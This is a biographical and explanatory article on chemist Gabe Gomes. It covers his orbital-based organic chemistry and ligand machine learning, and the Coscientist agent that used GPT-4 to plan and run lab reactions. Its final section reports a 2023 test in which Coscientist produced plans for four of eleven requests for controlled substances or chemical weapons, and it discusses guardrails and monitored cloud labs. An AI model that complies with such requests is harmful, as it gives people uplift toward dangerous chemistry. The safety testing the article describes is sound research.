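# Gabe Gomes: from computational organic chemistry to AI agents that run experiments

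## Training in Brazil, Florida and Toronto, and the move to Carnegie Mellon

Gabriel (Gabe) dos Passos Gomes is a Brazilian chemist and an assistant professor of chemistry and chemical engineering at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. His best-known work is Coscientist, a 2023 system he developed with Daniil Boiko, Robert MacKnight and others. It used a large language model (a neural network trained on large amounts of text to generate text, including computer code) to plan chemical experiments and run them on laboratory robots. Gomes trained as a computational organic chemist, calculating how carbon-based molecules behave, usually to explain or predict colleagues' experimental results. He began using machine learning only at the end of his doctorate.

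### Rio de Janeiro and the LASER fellowship

Gomes comes from a small town in the countryside of Rio de Janeiro state, and nobody in his family had gone to college. In *Chemistry, Computers, and Humans* (2023), an interview for the podcast Bringing Chemistry to Life recorded in December 2022, he recalled attending a week of short courses at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro while training as a chemistry technician in high school. It was the first university he had seen, and the first time he had seen people like himself working in one. He enrolled there, and on the second day a lecturer, Pierre Esteves, wrote Schrödinger's equation on the board and told the class that it contained all of chemistry and that they only had to solve it. The equation describes how electrons behave in a molecule, but it can be solved exactly only for the simplest cases, so computational chemists use approximations.

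Gomes started research with Esteves that year. A profile by IUPAC, the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, lists theoretical work on how nitro groups attach to aromatic rings, a project on methane clathrates (ice-like solids that trap gas), and an exchange year in Lisbon studying graphene oxides. He graduated in 2013. His degree included a fair amount of industrial chemistry and chemical engineering. He mentioned this background in the podcast when describing his posts in the chemistry and chemical engineering departments at Carnegie Mellon.

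Gomes came to the United States in 2014 on the LASER fellowship, which pays for Latin American students to spend two months doing research at Florida State University. Igor Alabugin, the organic chemist who became his doctoral adviser, recalled in Florida State University's *FSU chemistry alumnus named to ‘Talented 12’ list of top young scientists* (2022) that Gomes had written to him about the group's projects before arriving. A few days into their correspondence, Gomes sent his own calculation of how the energy changes during a reaction, which helped the group understand that reaction better. During the fellowship he worked on radical cascades, in which one ring closure sets off the next, and he began his doctorate in Alabugin's laboratory that autumn.

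Four years later he had co-authored 30 peer-reviewed papers. No other student at Florida State University is believed to have done this, according to the university's *Scientific sensation* (2019). The count is high partly because he collaborated widely, publishing with groups from nine countries, and a computational chemist can probably join more projects at once than someone who has to run the reactions. An IBM scholarship led to joint work on new polymers. Carnegie Mellon University's *Gabriel dos Passos Gomes* lists two awards he won in 2018, Florida State's top research award for graduate students and an American Chemical Society prize for explaining the mechanism of a gold-catalysed ring closure. It also lists his dissertation, *Controlling Chemical Reactivity with Stereoelectronic Effects*.

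### Stereoelectronic effects

An orbital is a region of a molecule that can hold up to two electrons. Some filled orbitals form bonds between atoms, and others are lone pairs, which belong to a single atom. Each bond also has an antibonding orbital, which is normally empty. Electrons that enter it weaken the bond. When a filled orbital sits next to an empty one and points the right way, some electron density moves into the empty one and the molecule's energy falls. A stereoelectronic effect is any influence on a molecule's shape or reactivity that depends on this kind of alignment.

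Alabugin, Gomes and Abdo, in *Hyperconjugation*, a 2018 review, give the standard estimate of the energy gained:

energy gain ≈ n × F² / ΔE

Here n is the number of electrons in the donating orbital, F measures how strongly the two orbitals interact, and ΔE is the energy gap between them. F depends on how the orbitals are aligned. Because F is squared, rotating a bond so that F halves cuts the gain to a quarter.

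The textbook example is the anomeric effect. It occurs in a six-membered ring of five carbons and one oxygen, the skeleton of many sugars, when a chlorine atom is attached to a carbon next to the oxygen. The chlorine can point outwards, roughly in the plane of the ring (equatorial), or straight up or down from it (axial). The axial form is more stable, even though crowding should favour the equatorial one. *Relative Interacting Atomic Energy Analysis of the Anomeric Effect* (Domingo, Ríos-Gutiérrez and Pérez, 2026) calculates the difference as 4.26 kilocalories per mole. At room temperature, about 1.4 is enough for a tenfold preference. In a ring made only of carbon, the same chlorine has almost no preference. The orbital explanation is that, in the axial position, a lone pair on the ring oxygen lines up with the antibonding orbital of the carbon–chlorine bond and donates electrons into it,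 which shortens the oxygen–carbon bond and lengthens the carbon–chlorine bond.

Chemists still argue over how much of the effect this donation explains. The older rival explanation is electrostatic repulsion between the charge distributions around the oxygen and the chlorine in the equatorial form. This accounts for the solvent's influence but, as Domingo and colleagues point out, not for the changed bond lengths. Calculations by Yirong Mo raise a more serious objection to the donation explanation, because they gave donation a far smaller part than most organic chemists had assumed. The disagreement is largely about how to measure donation. Chemists compare the real molecule with an imaginary one in which donation is switched off, and their methods build that imaginary molecule differently. Mo starts from orbitals that overlap, and Alabugin and colleagues reply that this exaggerates repulsion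 between groups by attributing to it electron density that belongs to donation. They use natural bond orbital analysis, which starts from orbitals that do not overlap, and Gomes's doctoral work depends on that choice.

### Why two peroxides can be safer than one

A peroxide contains two oxygen atoms joined by a weak bond, and peroxides tend to explode. But chemists in Moscow had made molecules with two or three peroxide groups, some of which melt above 100 °C without decomposing. Gomes, Vil', Terent'ev and Alabugin investigated why these molecules are so stable in *Stereoelectronic source of the anomalous stability of bis-peroxides* (2015), with Gomes as first author.

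They suspected an anomeric effect. They calculated the energies of molecules with up to three peroxide groups and used natural bond orbital analysis to see which orbitals were donating to which. A molecule with one peroxide group lacks the strong donation from an oxygen lone pair into a neighbouring carbon–oxygen antibonding orbital. The donation returns when two peroxide groups sit on either side of a single carbon, because each group then has a suitable acceptor nearby. In a six-membered ring, this stabilises the molecule by about 4 kilocalories per mole. Patrick Dussault, a peroxide chemist at the University of Nebraska who was not involved in the study, told Chemistry World (*From a curiosity to life-saving medicine*, 2015) that the result would help in designing new peroxides. This matters beyond explosives because the antimalarial drug artemisinin is also a peroxide.

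A calculation that explains something already known is fairly weak evidence for the explanation. The follow-up was a better test. If donation holds these rings together, bending a ring so that the orbitals no longer line up should stop it from forming. Gomes summarised the result in *Taming Oxygen-Rich Systems with Stereoelectronic Effects*, the abstract of a talk. With a three-carbon bridge straining the ring, the expected double peroxides did not appear. Hydrogen peroxide instead gave gram quantities of ozonides, which chemists normally need ozone to make. The experiment shows that reasoning from orbitals could lead to a new synthesis, but it does not settle the wider argument about the anomeric effect.

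### Toronto and the ligand library

Gomes gave that talk to the group of Alán Aspuru-Guzik, a chemist and computer scientist who was then moving from Harvard to the University of Toronto. In January 2019 Gomes joined the group as its computational organic chemist, alongside engineers, computer scientists and quantum computing specialists. In 2020 he received a Banting fellowship, a Canadian government award for postdoctoral researchers, for a project called "Designing Catalysts with Artificial Intelligence".

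A catalyst is a substance that speeds up a reaction, or steers it towards one product, without being used up. Many catalysts consist of a metal atom with other molecules, called ligands, bound to it. Changing the ligand can change the product, and chemists have mostly chosen ligands by experience. In *A Comprehensive Discovery Platform for Organophosphorus Ligands for Catalysis* (2022), Tobias Gensch, Gomes and colleagues tried to make this choice systematic for ligands that bind through a single phosphorus atom, using a platform they called kraken. It came from teams that decided to collaborate rather than compete, according to the Chemical Institute of Canada's *A new Kraken wakes to provide virtual AI calculated organic compounds*. Gensch, Gomes and Pascal Friederich contributed equally, and Aspuru-Guzik and Matthew Sigman of the University of Utah were the senior authors.

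The team ran quantum-mechanical calculations on 1,558 ligands. Ligands are flexible, and a side chain folded towards the metal takes up far more room than one folded away, so the team calculated 21,437 shapes, about 14 per ligand. From these they derived 190 descriptors for each ligand. A descriptor is a number that measures one feature, such as how much space the ligand fills around the metal or how readily its phosphorus gives up electrons. A chemist who has tested a couple of dozen ligands can fit a model that relates the descriptors to the results, then use it to rank ligands nobody has tried.

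That required a much larger library, and the calculations were too slow to build one. The 1,558 ligands contained 576 different groups attached to phosphorus, with three positions per ligand. Using the same group in two positions and any group in the third gives 576 × 576 = 331,776 possible ligands. The team trained machine learning models to estimate the descriptors for all of these. The simplest model adds up a fixed contribution from each group. It worked very well for some descriptors, but for 45 of the 190 it explained less than half of the variation. The final version combines seven models, and Gensch and colleagues still advise treating its output as estimates.

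They tried the platform on cross-coupling, a family of reactions that join two carbon-based fragments, usually with a palladium catalyst. Two other groups had each found ligands that preserved the three-dimensional arrangement of the starting material in similar couplings, but the two sets looked quite different. A model trained on one group's data identified exactly the ligands that the other group had found best. This is a nice result, though retrospective, since the answer had already been published. The model also proposed about 100 new ligands for such couplings, which were left for later experiments.

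### Letting an algorithm choose the next experiment

Even the right ligand needs the right conditions, and Gomes's work in Toronto on finding them involved Bayesian optimisation. This method fits a probabilistic model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next experiment. An invented example shows the steps.

Suppose a chemist wants the temperature that gives the best yield, the share of the theoretically possible product that a reaction produces. The chemist tests three of nine candidates, which run from 20 to 100 °C in steps of ten, and gets yields of 20% at 20 °C, 55% at 60 °C and 35% at 100 °C. The model predicts a yield for every untested temperature, with an uncertainty that grows with the distance from the nearest tested temperature. A simple rule is to add the predicted yield and the uncertainty, and pick the temperature with the highest total.

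| Temperature | Predicted yield | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 °C | 30 | 6 | 36 |
| 40 °C | 42 | 12 | 54 |
| 50 °C | 52 | 6 | 58 |
| 70 °C | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| 80 °C | 49 | 12 | 61 |
| 90 °C | 42 | 6 | 48 |

The next run is at 80 °C, even though the model predicts a higher yield at 70 °C, because its prediction for 80 °C is less certain. Say the yield there is 66%. The chemist refits the model, which now predicts a yield of 64% at 70 °C, with an uncertainty of 4 points, for a top score of 68. That run yields 63%. After another refit, none of the four remaining temperatures scores above 66, so the search stops after five of the nine possible experiments. The saving is modest with one variable, but five variables at ten settings each give 100,000 combinations, too many for a chemist to run.

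Christensen, Yunker and colleagues (2021), in *Data-science driven autonomous process optimization*, connected algorithms of this type to a robot that mixed the reactions and an instrument that measured the products. The results went straight back to the algorithm, which proposed the next eight reactions. They tested the system on a palladium cross-coupling whose starting material has a double bond with a particular geometry. The chemists wanted to keep that geometry, but the usual ligands tend to flip it. The best conditions from manual searches gave 60% of the desired product.

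In the first campaign, the chemists picked 12 ligands by intuition. After 120 runs over 60 hours, the best yield was 65%, hardly an improvement. For the second, they sorted 365 commercially available ligands into 24 clusters by computed descriptors. They skipped one cluster because its ligands boiled too easily and chose one ligand from each of the others. These 23 ligands gave a best yield of 73% in a campaign of 192 runs, and the ratio of wanted to unwanted geometry rose from 1.6 to 2.5. Repeat runs of a standard reaction varied by only one or two percentage points, too little to explain the gain.

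The cause is less clear. Christensen and colleagues blame bias in the chemists' first list, but the second campaign also had nearly twice as many ligands and 60% more runs, and a longer list chosen by intuition might also have done better. The firmest lesson is probably that an optimiser can only choose from the ligands it is given. Giving the descriptors to the algorithm in a third campaign barely helped. The yield was 74%, and the search settled less clearly on the best ligand. The comparison with older methods is weaker still. The team estimated that design of experiments, in which the chemist fixes a statistical plan in advance, would have needed 621 runs, but they did not carry it out.

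Gomes was the seventh of eleven authors. The descriptors came from the kraken project, which suggests that he worked on them. The senior authors were Sigman, Aspuru-Guzik and Jason Hein of the University of British Columbia.

This is probably also the "Merck" project that Gomes described in the podcast, in which Bayesian optimisation steered high-throughput robots on a difficult cross-coupling that had resisted the usual techniques. Melodie Christensen, the first author, worked at Merck & Co. as well as in Hein's department, and the chemistry matches his description. But Gomes didn't name a paper, and the episode's reading list, Thermo Fisher Scientific's *Bringing Chemistry to Life* (2023), includes kraken but not this study. One detail also doesn't quite match, since Gomes mentioned design of experiments among the techniques already in use on the reaction, whereas the paper describes manual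 searches.

### The programme at Carnegie Mellon

Duffy (2021) announced in *Introducing Isaac Garcia-Bosch and Gabriel Gomes* that Gomes's group would combine machine learning, organic chemistry and robotic synthesis. Gomes moved to Carnegie Mellon in January 2022, and that summer *Chemical & Engineering News* named him to its Talented 12, an annual list of young scientists to watch.

By December, when he recorded the podcast, the plan was more detailed. The group wanted to discover and improve reactions and catalysts, and it was building optimisers that incorporate knowledge of a reaction's mechanism and so need fewer experiments. This work most clearly combines his doctoral research with his work in Toronto. The group later returned to orbital data in its machine learning as well. Another project adapted directed evolution, which improves enzymes through rounds of mutation and selection,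 to run on a computer. Gomes was also setting up a laboratory where robots would run all the reactions, controlled by a Bayesian optimiser or a program that learns by trial and error.

He did not expect robots to take over everything a skilled organic chemist does. Some reactions need specialised hands and equipment, he said, and automating the rest would free those chemists for harder problems. He was more insistent that automation should not copy manual work. Chemists use flasks because they suit hands, but a machine doesn't need them. His example was a synthesiser that carries out reactions in flowing liquid, designed by his collaborator Kerry Gilmore at the University of Connecticut. Flow chemistry takes a lot of tuning before it performs well, and the optimisers could be used for that.

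Carnegie Mellon was meanwhile preparing to open a cloud laboratory, where researchers run instruments remotely by submitting experiments as code. Gomes put the investment at 45 million dollars and hoped the lab would open experiments to people who cannot spend long hours in a lab, or cannot work in one at all. He mentioned language models only briefly. ChatGPT had been public for little more than a week, and he called it "a really amazing and fun tool" but warned that such models' answers sound so confident that users may not question whether they are right. He thought that telling fact from fiction would be a job for well-trained scientists.

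## Coscientist: how a language model came to plan and run chemical experiments

Carnegie Mellon was preparing a cloud laboratory whose users would have to write every experiment as code, and Gomes worried that few chemists and biologists would do it. In *The chemist who taught AI to run the lab*, a March 2026 interview in Scientific American, he joked that organic chemists in particular think of their lab as their kingdom. To use the new laboratory, they would have to leave the bench and learn an unfamiliar programming language.

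Since October 2022, Gomes's group had been trying to adapt language models to scientific tasks, starting with the older models GPT-2 and BERT, without much success. When OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, Boiko, one of his doctoral students, sent round screenshots of the technical report, and Gomes thought they were a joke. According to his fullest account of what followed, given in *Breaking Boundaries* on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Gomes built a rough prototype on a Friday. At six that Sunday morning he woke up with the idea that GPT-4 could turn a chemist's plain English into the code the cloud laboratory needed, and he messaged Boiko and MacKnight. Boiko had a working version in less than a day. When he announced it on Slack with the words "AGI is here", meaning artificial general intelligence, Gomes told him he couldn't joke about that.

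The preprint is dated 11 April, four weeks after GPT-4 came out. The journal version, *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023), appeared in Nature that December.

Gomes led the team and supplied the problem and the idea, but nobody used his prototype, and he says he is not a good coder. Boiko designed the general architecture and the experimental tests and analysed the reaction samples. MacKnight designed the part that searches technical documentation. Stoughton describes this division of labour in *Meet 'Coscientist,' your AI lab partner*, an article for the US National Science Foundation, which helped fund both students. The fourth author, Ben Kline, worked at Emerald Cloud Lab, whose system Carnegie Mellon was adopting, and collaborated on the tests there.

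### The cloud laboratory

Two Carnegie Mellon alumni founded Emerald, which runs its own facility in South San Francisco. Both robots and technicians carry out its customers' experiments, partly because machines still handle powders badly. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that the customers were mostly pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies, which Emerald did not name. The Pittsburgh copy was meant to serve Carnegie Mellon's researchers first and other universities later.

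Tradeline's *Carnegie Mellon to Open First-Ever Academic Cloud Lab* (2023) put the cloud lab's cost at 40 million dollars. Gomes said 45 million in 2022 and has since said 50 million. Rounding and later additions could explain the differences.

According to Duffy's *CMU-Designed Artificially Intelligent Coscientist Automates Scientific Discovery*, the university planned to open the lab in early 2024 with more than 200 instruments. The lab seems to have been completed. *The World's First University Cloud Lab*, a project page by the architects, Strada, describes a finished space of 16,551 square feet. It is less clear how much research the lab now supports. Even in his 2026 interview, Gomes talked about the plan for the lab and not about experiments done in it.

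The published Coscientist experiments took place elsewhere, because the Pittsburgh lab did not exist yet. Most ran on a small robot, made by the company Opentrons, that draws up and dispenses measured volumes of liquid, and one ran at Emerald. Gomes has a stake in this technology. He told the podcast that he was Emerald's AI scientific expert and that he and Boiko were founding a company to sell a version of Coscientist.

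### From one sentence to two reactions

An LLM takes in text and predicts what is most likely to follow. Hocky and White (2026), in *Looking back and to the future*, describe its training as compressing much of what people have written into billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. By itself, the model only produces more text. An agent is an LLM set up to choose and carry out a series of actions with tools, receiving the result of each action before choosing the next.

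Tools also make up for things the model does badly. Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024) point out in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* that GPT-4 could not reliably multiply 12,345 by 98,765. A chemist needs correct volumes, so Boiko had the model write and run a short program for the arithmetic.

In Coscientist, a copy of GPT-4 called the Planner directs the work. Its standing instructions describe four commands. When the Planner writes one of them, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result as if it were a new message from the user.

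| Command | What happens |
|---|---|
| GOOGLE | A second LLM writes search queries, reads web pages and sends back an answer |
| PYTHON | A sealed-off container runs the Planner's code, with no LLM involved |
| DOCUMENTATION | A search module finds and summarises the relevant parts of an instrument's manual |
| EXPERIMENT | The code goes to a robot or cloud laboratory, or a person gets a written procedure |

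In the most demanding laboratory test, the team asked Coscientist to perform Suzuki and Sonogashira reactions. Both are palladium-catalysed cross-couplings that can start from an aryl halide, a flat carbon ring with a halogen atom attached. The Suzuki reaction joins the ring to a boronic acid, and the Sonogashira reaction joins it to an alkyne, a molecule with a carbon–carbon triple bond. The team supplied a plate holding one boronic acid, one alkyne, several aryl halides, two catalysts, two bases and a solvent. Coscientist had to work out which of these to combine for each reaction.

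Coscientist started by looking up the reactions. About half the pages it visited were on Wikipedia, though chemistry journals were also among its main sources. It then chose the ingredients. Its choices varied from run to run, but Boiko and colleagues found no chemical blunders, such as putting the boronic acid into the Sonogashira reaction. Next it calculated the volumes and wrote a program for the robot. The design took less than four minutes.

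Coscientist's program used the wrong name for one of the commands that controlled the robot's module for heating and shaking the plate. Opentrons had released the module after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model could not have learned the right name. Coscientist searched the documentation, corrected the program and ran it successfully. Boiko then analysed the mixtures by gas chromatography–mass spectrometry, which separates the components and identifies them by the masses of their fragments, and found both expected products.

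People moved the plates by hand but made none of the decisions, although they had put a workable set of ingredients on the plate beforehand. The analysis shows only that the products formed, not that the yield was good. The chemistry is an undergraduate exercise, but it was impressive that one system turned an English sentence into a working robot program and repaired the program along the way.

### How the documentation search works

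The repair depended on finding the right page of a long manual. A keyword search fails when the question and the manual use different words. Coscientist used another OpenAI model, ada, to convert each section of the manual into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings had similar numbers. It then converted the Planner's question the same way and retrieved the sections with the closest vectors. The Planner could therefore ask about warming and mixing a plate and find the heater–shaker page even if neither word appeared there. Engineers now call this retrieval-augmented generation. Boiko had worked on search as a machine learning engineer at VK, a Russian internet company, and Gomes credits that experience for much of the solution.

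Emerald's programming language was a harder case because GPT-4 had not learned it. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, had asked for Emerald code while testing an early version of GPT-4 for OpenAI, and the model produced made-up code with very realistic syntax. Coscientist avoided this by finding the right function in Emerald's guide and then having a separate copy of GPT-4 condense that function's documentation for the Planner.

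The resulting code ran at Emerald and analysed a standard caffeine sample by liquid chromatography, which separates a mixture by pumping it through a packed column. Emerald's own software chose the column and most other settings. An air bubble went in with the sample, and Boiko and colleagues took this as a reason to develop automatic quality control for cloud laboratories. The link that had motivated the project worked, but the published demonstration of it is a single routine measurement, flawed by the air bubble.

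### Planning syntheses and painting plates

The team also tested the parts separately. For synthesis planning, they asked several models how to make seven common compounds: aspirin, acetaminophen (paracetamol), ibuprofen, nitroaniline, phenolphthalein, ethyl acetate and benzoic acid. They scored the answers from 1 to 5 without running the syntheses. A 5 meant a very detailed and correct procedure, a 4 lacked only the quantities, a 3 had the right chemistry but no step-by-step instructions, and anything lower counted as a failure.

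GPT-4 with web search got full marks in every trial for aspirin, acetaminophen, nitroaniline and phenolphthalein. It was the only model to score a 3 for ibuprofen, which every model without web access got wrong. Some other models did better on ethyl acetate and benzoic acid, possibly because these compounds are so common that the models had already seen good procedures for them. GPT-3.5 did worse with the same search tool, mainly because it often failed to follow the required format. Boiko and colleagues concede that the scoring is subjective.

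Coscientist's first work with the liquid-handling robot used food colouring. The first instruction was to draw something cute on a plate of 96 small wells, and it drew a fish. In the published tests, it drew a red cross, a yellow rectangle and a blue diagonal, and coloured every other row. For these tests it had only the robot's documentation and no internet access.

In another task, Coscientist used the robot with an instrument that measures how much light of each wavelength a liquid absorbs. Three wells held red, yellow and blue liquids, and Coscientist had to find out which was where. It prepared small samples, asked for the measurement and wrote code to find the wavelength each sample absorbed most. It solved the problem only after the researchers prompted it to think about how different colours absorb light, which is a substantial hint for a problem this simple.

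### The yield game

The last test came closest to the group's main interest, finding the best conditions for a reaction. It was a game of at most 20 turns. At each turn the model chose a combination of ingredients, explained the choice and learned the yield. The yields came from two published datasets in which chemists had already measured every combination the model could choose, so no one ran any reactions for the test. One dataset covered Suzuki couplings and the other Buchwald–Hartwig couplings, which join carbon to nitrogen. Twenty turns covered 5.2% of the possible combinations in the first and 6.9% in the second, so the datasets had roughly 385 and 290 combinations.

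Some reactions give high yields whatever the conditions, so the team did not compare raw yields. They used a measure called normalised advantage:

normalised advantage = (yield − average yield) / (maximum yield − average yield)

The average and the maximum are taken over all the combinations. A score of 1 means the player has found the best one, 0 is what random choices get on average, and a negative score is worse than that. Suppose the average yield is 40% and the maximum is 90%. The denominator is then 50, and a yield of 65% scores (65 − 40) / 50 = 0.5. Four turns of an invented game might go like this:

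| Turn | Yield | Normalised advantage | Best so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 65% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 55% | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The last column can only rise, even for a player who guesses at random. Twenty random picks have about a 64% chance of including at least one of the best 5% of combinations. The score for each turn is therefore better evidence of learning, and GPT-4's scores did increase as the game went on. In games where the team first gave GPT-4 the yields of ten random combinations, its opening choices were better, but its best result by the end was about the same.

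GPT-4 also beat Bayesian optimisation, the method Gomes had worked with in Toronto, on both measures, but the optimiser did poorly. Its score per turn stayed near zero throughout, so its average choice was no better than a random one. Boiko and colleagues suggest that it may have been using its turns to explore, and that the best result so far is the fairer comparison. GPT-4 was ahead on that measure too, though Gomes later described the optimiser as "not too, too powerful". The group returned to the comparison in a 2025 benchmark.

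Both datasets had been public since 2018, so GPT-4 may have seen them in training. The team argues that GPT-4's first guesses would have been better if it had remembered the data. That is a decent argument against GPT-4 having memorised the tables, but it may still have picked up a general sense of which ligands and bases suit these reactions from the many papers that discuss them. A human chemist would use such knowledge too, but it would help much less with a truly new reaction.

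Gomes found the explanations as useful as the scores. A Bayesian optimiser proposes an experiment without giving a chemical reason, whereas GPT-4's output might include one, such as testing an additive that pulls electrons away more strongly. He himself puts "chemical reasoning" in quotation marks, and the game did not test whether the stated reasons determined the choices. Outsiders can't easily check because the group withheld the full code and prompts on safety grounds.

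### Was it the first?

Carnegie Mellon claimed too much when it announced that a "non-organic intelligent system" had for the first time designed, planned and executed a chemistry experiment. *An all-round AI-Chemist with a scientific mind* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) had described such a system at the University of Science and Technology of China seven months before the Coscientist preprint. In one test, the researchers asked it for a biologically compatible substance that glows when its molecules clump together. Its software searched 15,979 papers and found 4,865 candidate molecules, which expert-written rules cut to 306. From the 15 that the papers mentioned most often, it chose berberine chloride, the only one that glows in visible light. A mobile robot then weighed out the compound, dissolved it and measured the glow at different concentrations to find the best one.

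Zhu and colleagues list earlier machines, among them a mobile robot that used Bayesian optimisation to choose its experiments. Gomes made a narrower claim to Stoughton, that no artificial system had previously planned, designed and executed "this complex reaction". Even this claim needs qualifying, because the Merck project on which he was a co-author had already let an algorithm choose conditions for a palladium cross-coupling that a robot then ran. At the University of Illinois, an AI system and a molecule-making machine had also searched together for widely usable reaction conditions, as the university's *AI, molecule machine join forces to generalize automated chemistry* describes. In the Merck project, though, people chose the reaction and set the options the algorithm chose from, whereas Coscientist began with little more than the reaction's name.

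The new element was a general-purpose language model, which could read ordinary web pages and manuals without a text-mining system built for the job. The teams behind Coscientist and ChemCrow share the credit for this, and they released their preprints together. Bran and colleagues built ChemCrow, also an agent, with Andrew White, then at the University of Rochester, and Philippe Schwaller at EPFL in Switzerland. ChemCrow gave GPT-4 a set of 18 chemistry tools and made it alternate between writing down a thought, using a tool and reading the result. It made an insect repellent and three known catalysts through IBM's robotic platform, RoboRXN. When the platform rejected a procedure, for example because it used too little solvent, ChemCrow revised the procedure until it passed.

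ChemCrow's syntheses were arguably more ambitious chemically, while Coscientist worked more directly with the hardware, writing code from the manuals. Bran and colleagues call ChemCrow "one of the first" systems of its kind. The overclaim came from the university. The Coscientist paper mentions ChemCrow as parallel work, and Gomes credits White and Schwaller by name and calls them friends and collaborators.

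### AI chemists by 2026

Coscientist's tests mostly measured whether a task succeeded and gave little information about how often each kind of error occurred. In *AutoLabs*, Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2026) measured some of these errors in a similar agent at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. They compared 20 versions of it on five experiments for which experts had written the correct procedures. The largest improvement came from using a model trained to reason step by step, which cut errors in chemical amounts by more than 85% on complex tasks. The agent writes simple, structured steps that conventional software translates into the robot's code, because the researchers found this more reliable than having the agent write the code itself. A person still checks the steps before anything runs.

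OpenAI has meanwhile connected its models to much larger laboratories. It paired GPT-5 with Ginkgo Bioworks' cloud laboratory to lower the cost of making proteins without living cells. The model designed batches of experiments and used the results of each batch to plan the next. It could still make elementary mistakes. When the team offered it new ingredients, it included so many that its designs called for a negative amount of water, Scientific American reported, and the lab ran those experiments at a slightly larger volume.

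OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes the clearest advance on Coscientist. Coscientist had carried out reactions it could look up, but OpenAI asked the new system to improve one and let it decide how. The system combined GPT-5.4 with Maria, an AI system with its own automated laboratory, built by the company Molecule.one. GPT-5.4 generated and ranked thousands of research proposals, and chemists picked four from the top of the list. One concerned the Chan–Lam coupling, which joins carbon to nitrogen and gives poor yields with primary sulfonamides, a group of compounds important in medicines. GPT-5.4's suggestion to add a mild oxidant such as TEMPO surprised the chemists.

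Maria ran 10,080 reactions in two rounds. The average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%, and the share of reactions yielding more than 30% rose from 15.6% to 37.5%. These yields are still modest, but drug chemists often need only enough of a compound to test it. When chemists repeated 14 of the couplings by hand at a larger scale, the yield improved in 11 and more than doubled in eight of those. Of the other three proposals, experiments supported two and disproved one.

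Besides carrying plates, people wrote the prompts, chose the proposals, prepared reagents and corrected the experimental plans. The largest correction was to rule out a solvent that might have reacted with some of the oxidants. OpenAI therefore calls the process "near-autonomous" and says it does not show that AI can run a chemistry research programme alone.

By November, Molecule.one had done something similar with Google DeepMind. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* reports that within 31 days, Gemini 4 and Maria conceived and validated a new one-pot process, in which all the steps take place in a single vessel. The process removes a nitrogen atom to link two common types of starting material through a carbon–carbon bond. A Russian-language news report, *Искусственный интеллект ускоряет научные открытия*, says that the work began on 2 October and that the system proposed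 the reaction three days later. The system then took 30 minutes to draft a plan for 384 experiments, which chemists checked and corrected before the lab ran it.

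## Gomes on the misuse of AI in chemistry

Coscientist turned one sentence of English into two working reactions, and the same process could be applied to harmful chemistry. Scientists and policymakers call research or tools "dual use" when they can both help and harm. The problem is older than language models. Software that predicts whether a molecule is toxic helps a drug company drop a bad candidate, but somebody else could use it to look for poisons. In *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models*, the April 2023 preprint that introduced Coscientist, Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes mentioned this precedent and then tested how their own system responded to dangerous requests.

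### The 2023 test

Four of the 11 requests for controlled substances or chemical weapons (36%) produced a plan. The other seven ended in a refusal, five of them only after a web search. Nobody made any of the substances.

Boiko and colleagues called the 36% alarming and thought the refusals were fragile too. This was fair as a warning. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to turn down harmful requests, but in the test that training did not work reliably once the model was connected to a search engine and laboratory software.

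The percentage is a weak measurement. Even if the team had drawn the 11 requests at random, four out of 11 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 69%. The percentage also combines chemical weapons with controlled drugs, some of which have legitimate medical uses, and a count of plans gives little indication of whether they would have worked. The team tested GPT-4 as it stood in spring 2023, so the figure does not describe later systems. Later tests are also much larger. *SafeScientist*, a 2025 project on safer AI agents for science, includes 240 high-risk tasks in six fields and 120 on the risky use of tools.

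Even a bigger sample would not show how much further a person gets with the system than without it, a difference researchers call uplift. This comparison matters most because a plan that someone could have found in a library adds little danger. In a biology example from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, people without a scientific background wrote laboratory protocols, some with the help of leading AI models and some with only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher in the group with AI help, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. This figure compares odds rather than probabilities, so if 10% of the internet-only group had succeeded, for example, about 34% of the other group would have. Boiko and colleagues made no such comparison for chemistry, and the biology figure is not a substitute for one.

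### Guardrails and monitored laboratories

At the end of the preprint, Gomes and his coauthors called on OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, DeepMind and Anthropic to do as much as they could to make their models safe, and asked physical scientists to help the companies build guardrails. For systems like their own, they recommended that specialists review sensitive experiments beforehand and that a separate model screen for potentially harmful structures before a request reaches the agent. Their other recommendations, such as encryption, access control and well-maintained data sources, are ordinary good practice. Human review has the biggest drawback, because Coscientist was notable for needing so few human decisions.

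Boiko and colleagues also argued that a fully monitored cloud laboratory is safer than a machine that someone connects to a network, because the company running the laboratory can screen what customers submit and watch what happens. Soon after the Nature paper came out, Gomes added on The Cognitive Revolution that a cloud lab traces everything and keeps an enormous amount of data about each experiment. He said that Emerald had its own safety checks, but that what existed was "definitely not enough". Gomes advises Emerald, so he has an interest in arguing that cloud labs are safer, though hardly in saying that the existing checks are inadequate.

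The argument seems right, but only for experiments sent to a monitored laboratory. Most of Coscientist's published experiments were not sent to one, and a person could also carry out its procedures by hand. Cloud laboratories can therefore be a safer place to use such agents without making the agents themselves much safer.

### The withheld code

Gomes told the podcast that he had trouble sleeping for months because he worried about what people might do with the system. He also feared that a single bad incident would turn the public against the technology despite its benefits. The team's main precaution was to keep most of its data, code and prompts private.

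In April 2023, Boiko and colleagues intended to release everything with later versions of the preprint, but in the Nature paper that December they made full release conditional on the United States developing regulations for AI and its scientific applications. They gave the journal's reviewers access to Coscientist through a web application and published a simpler version of the software, cautioning that it might not produce the same results. They also moved the misuse test, which had filled a section of the preprint, to the supplementary information.

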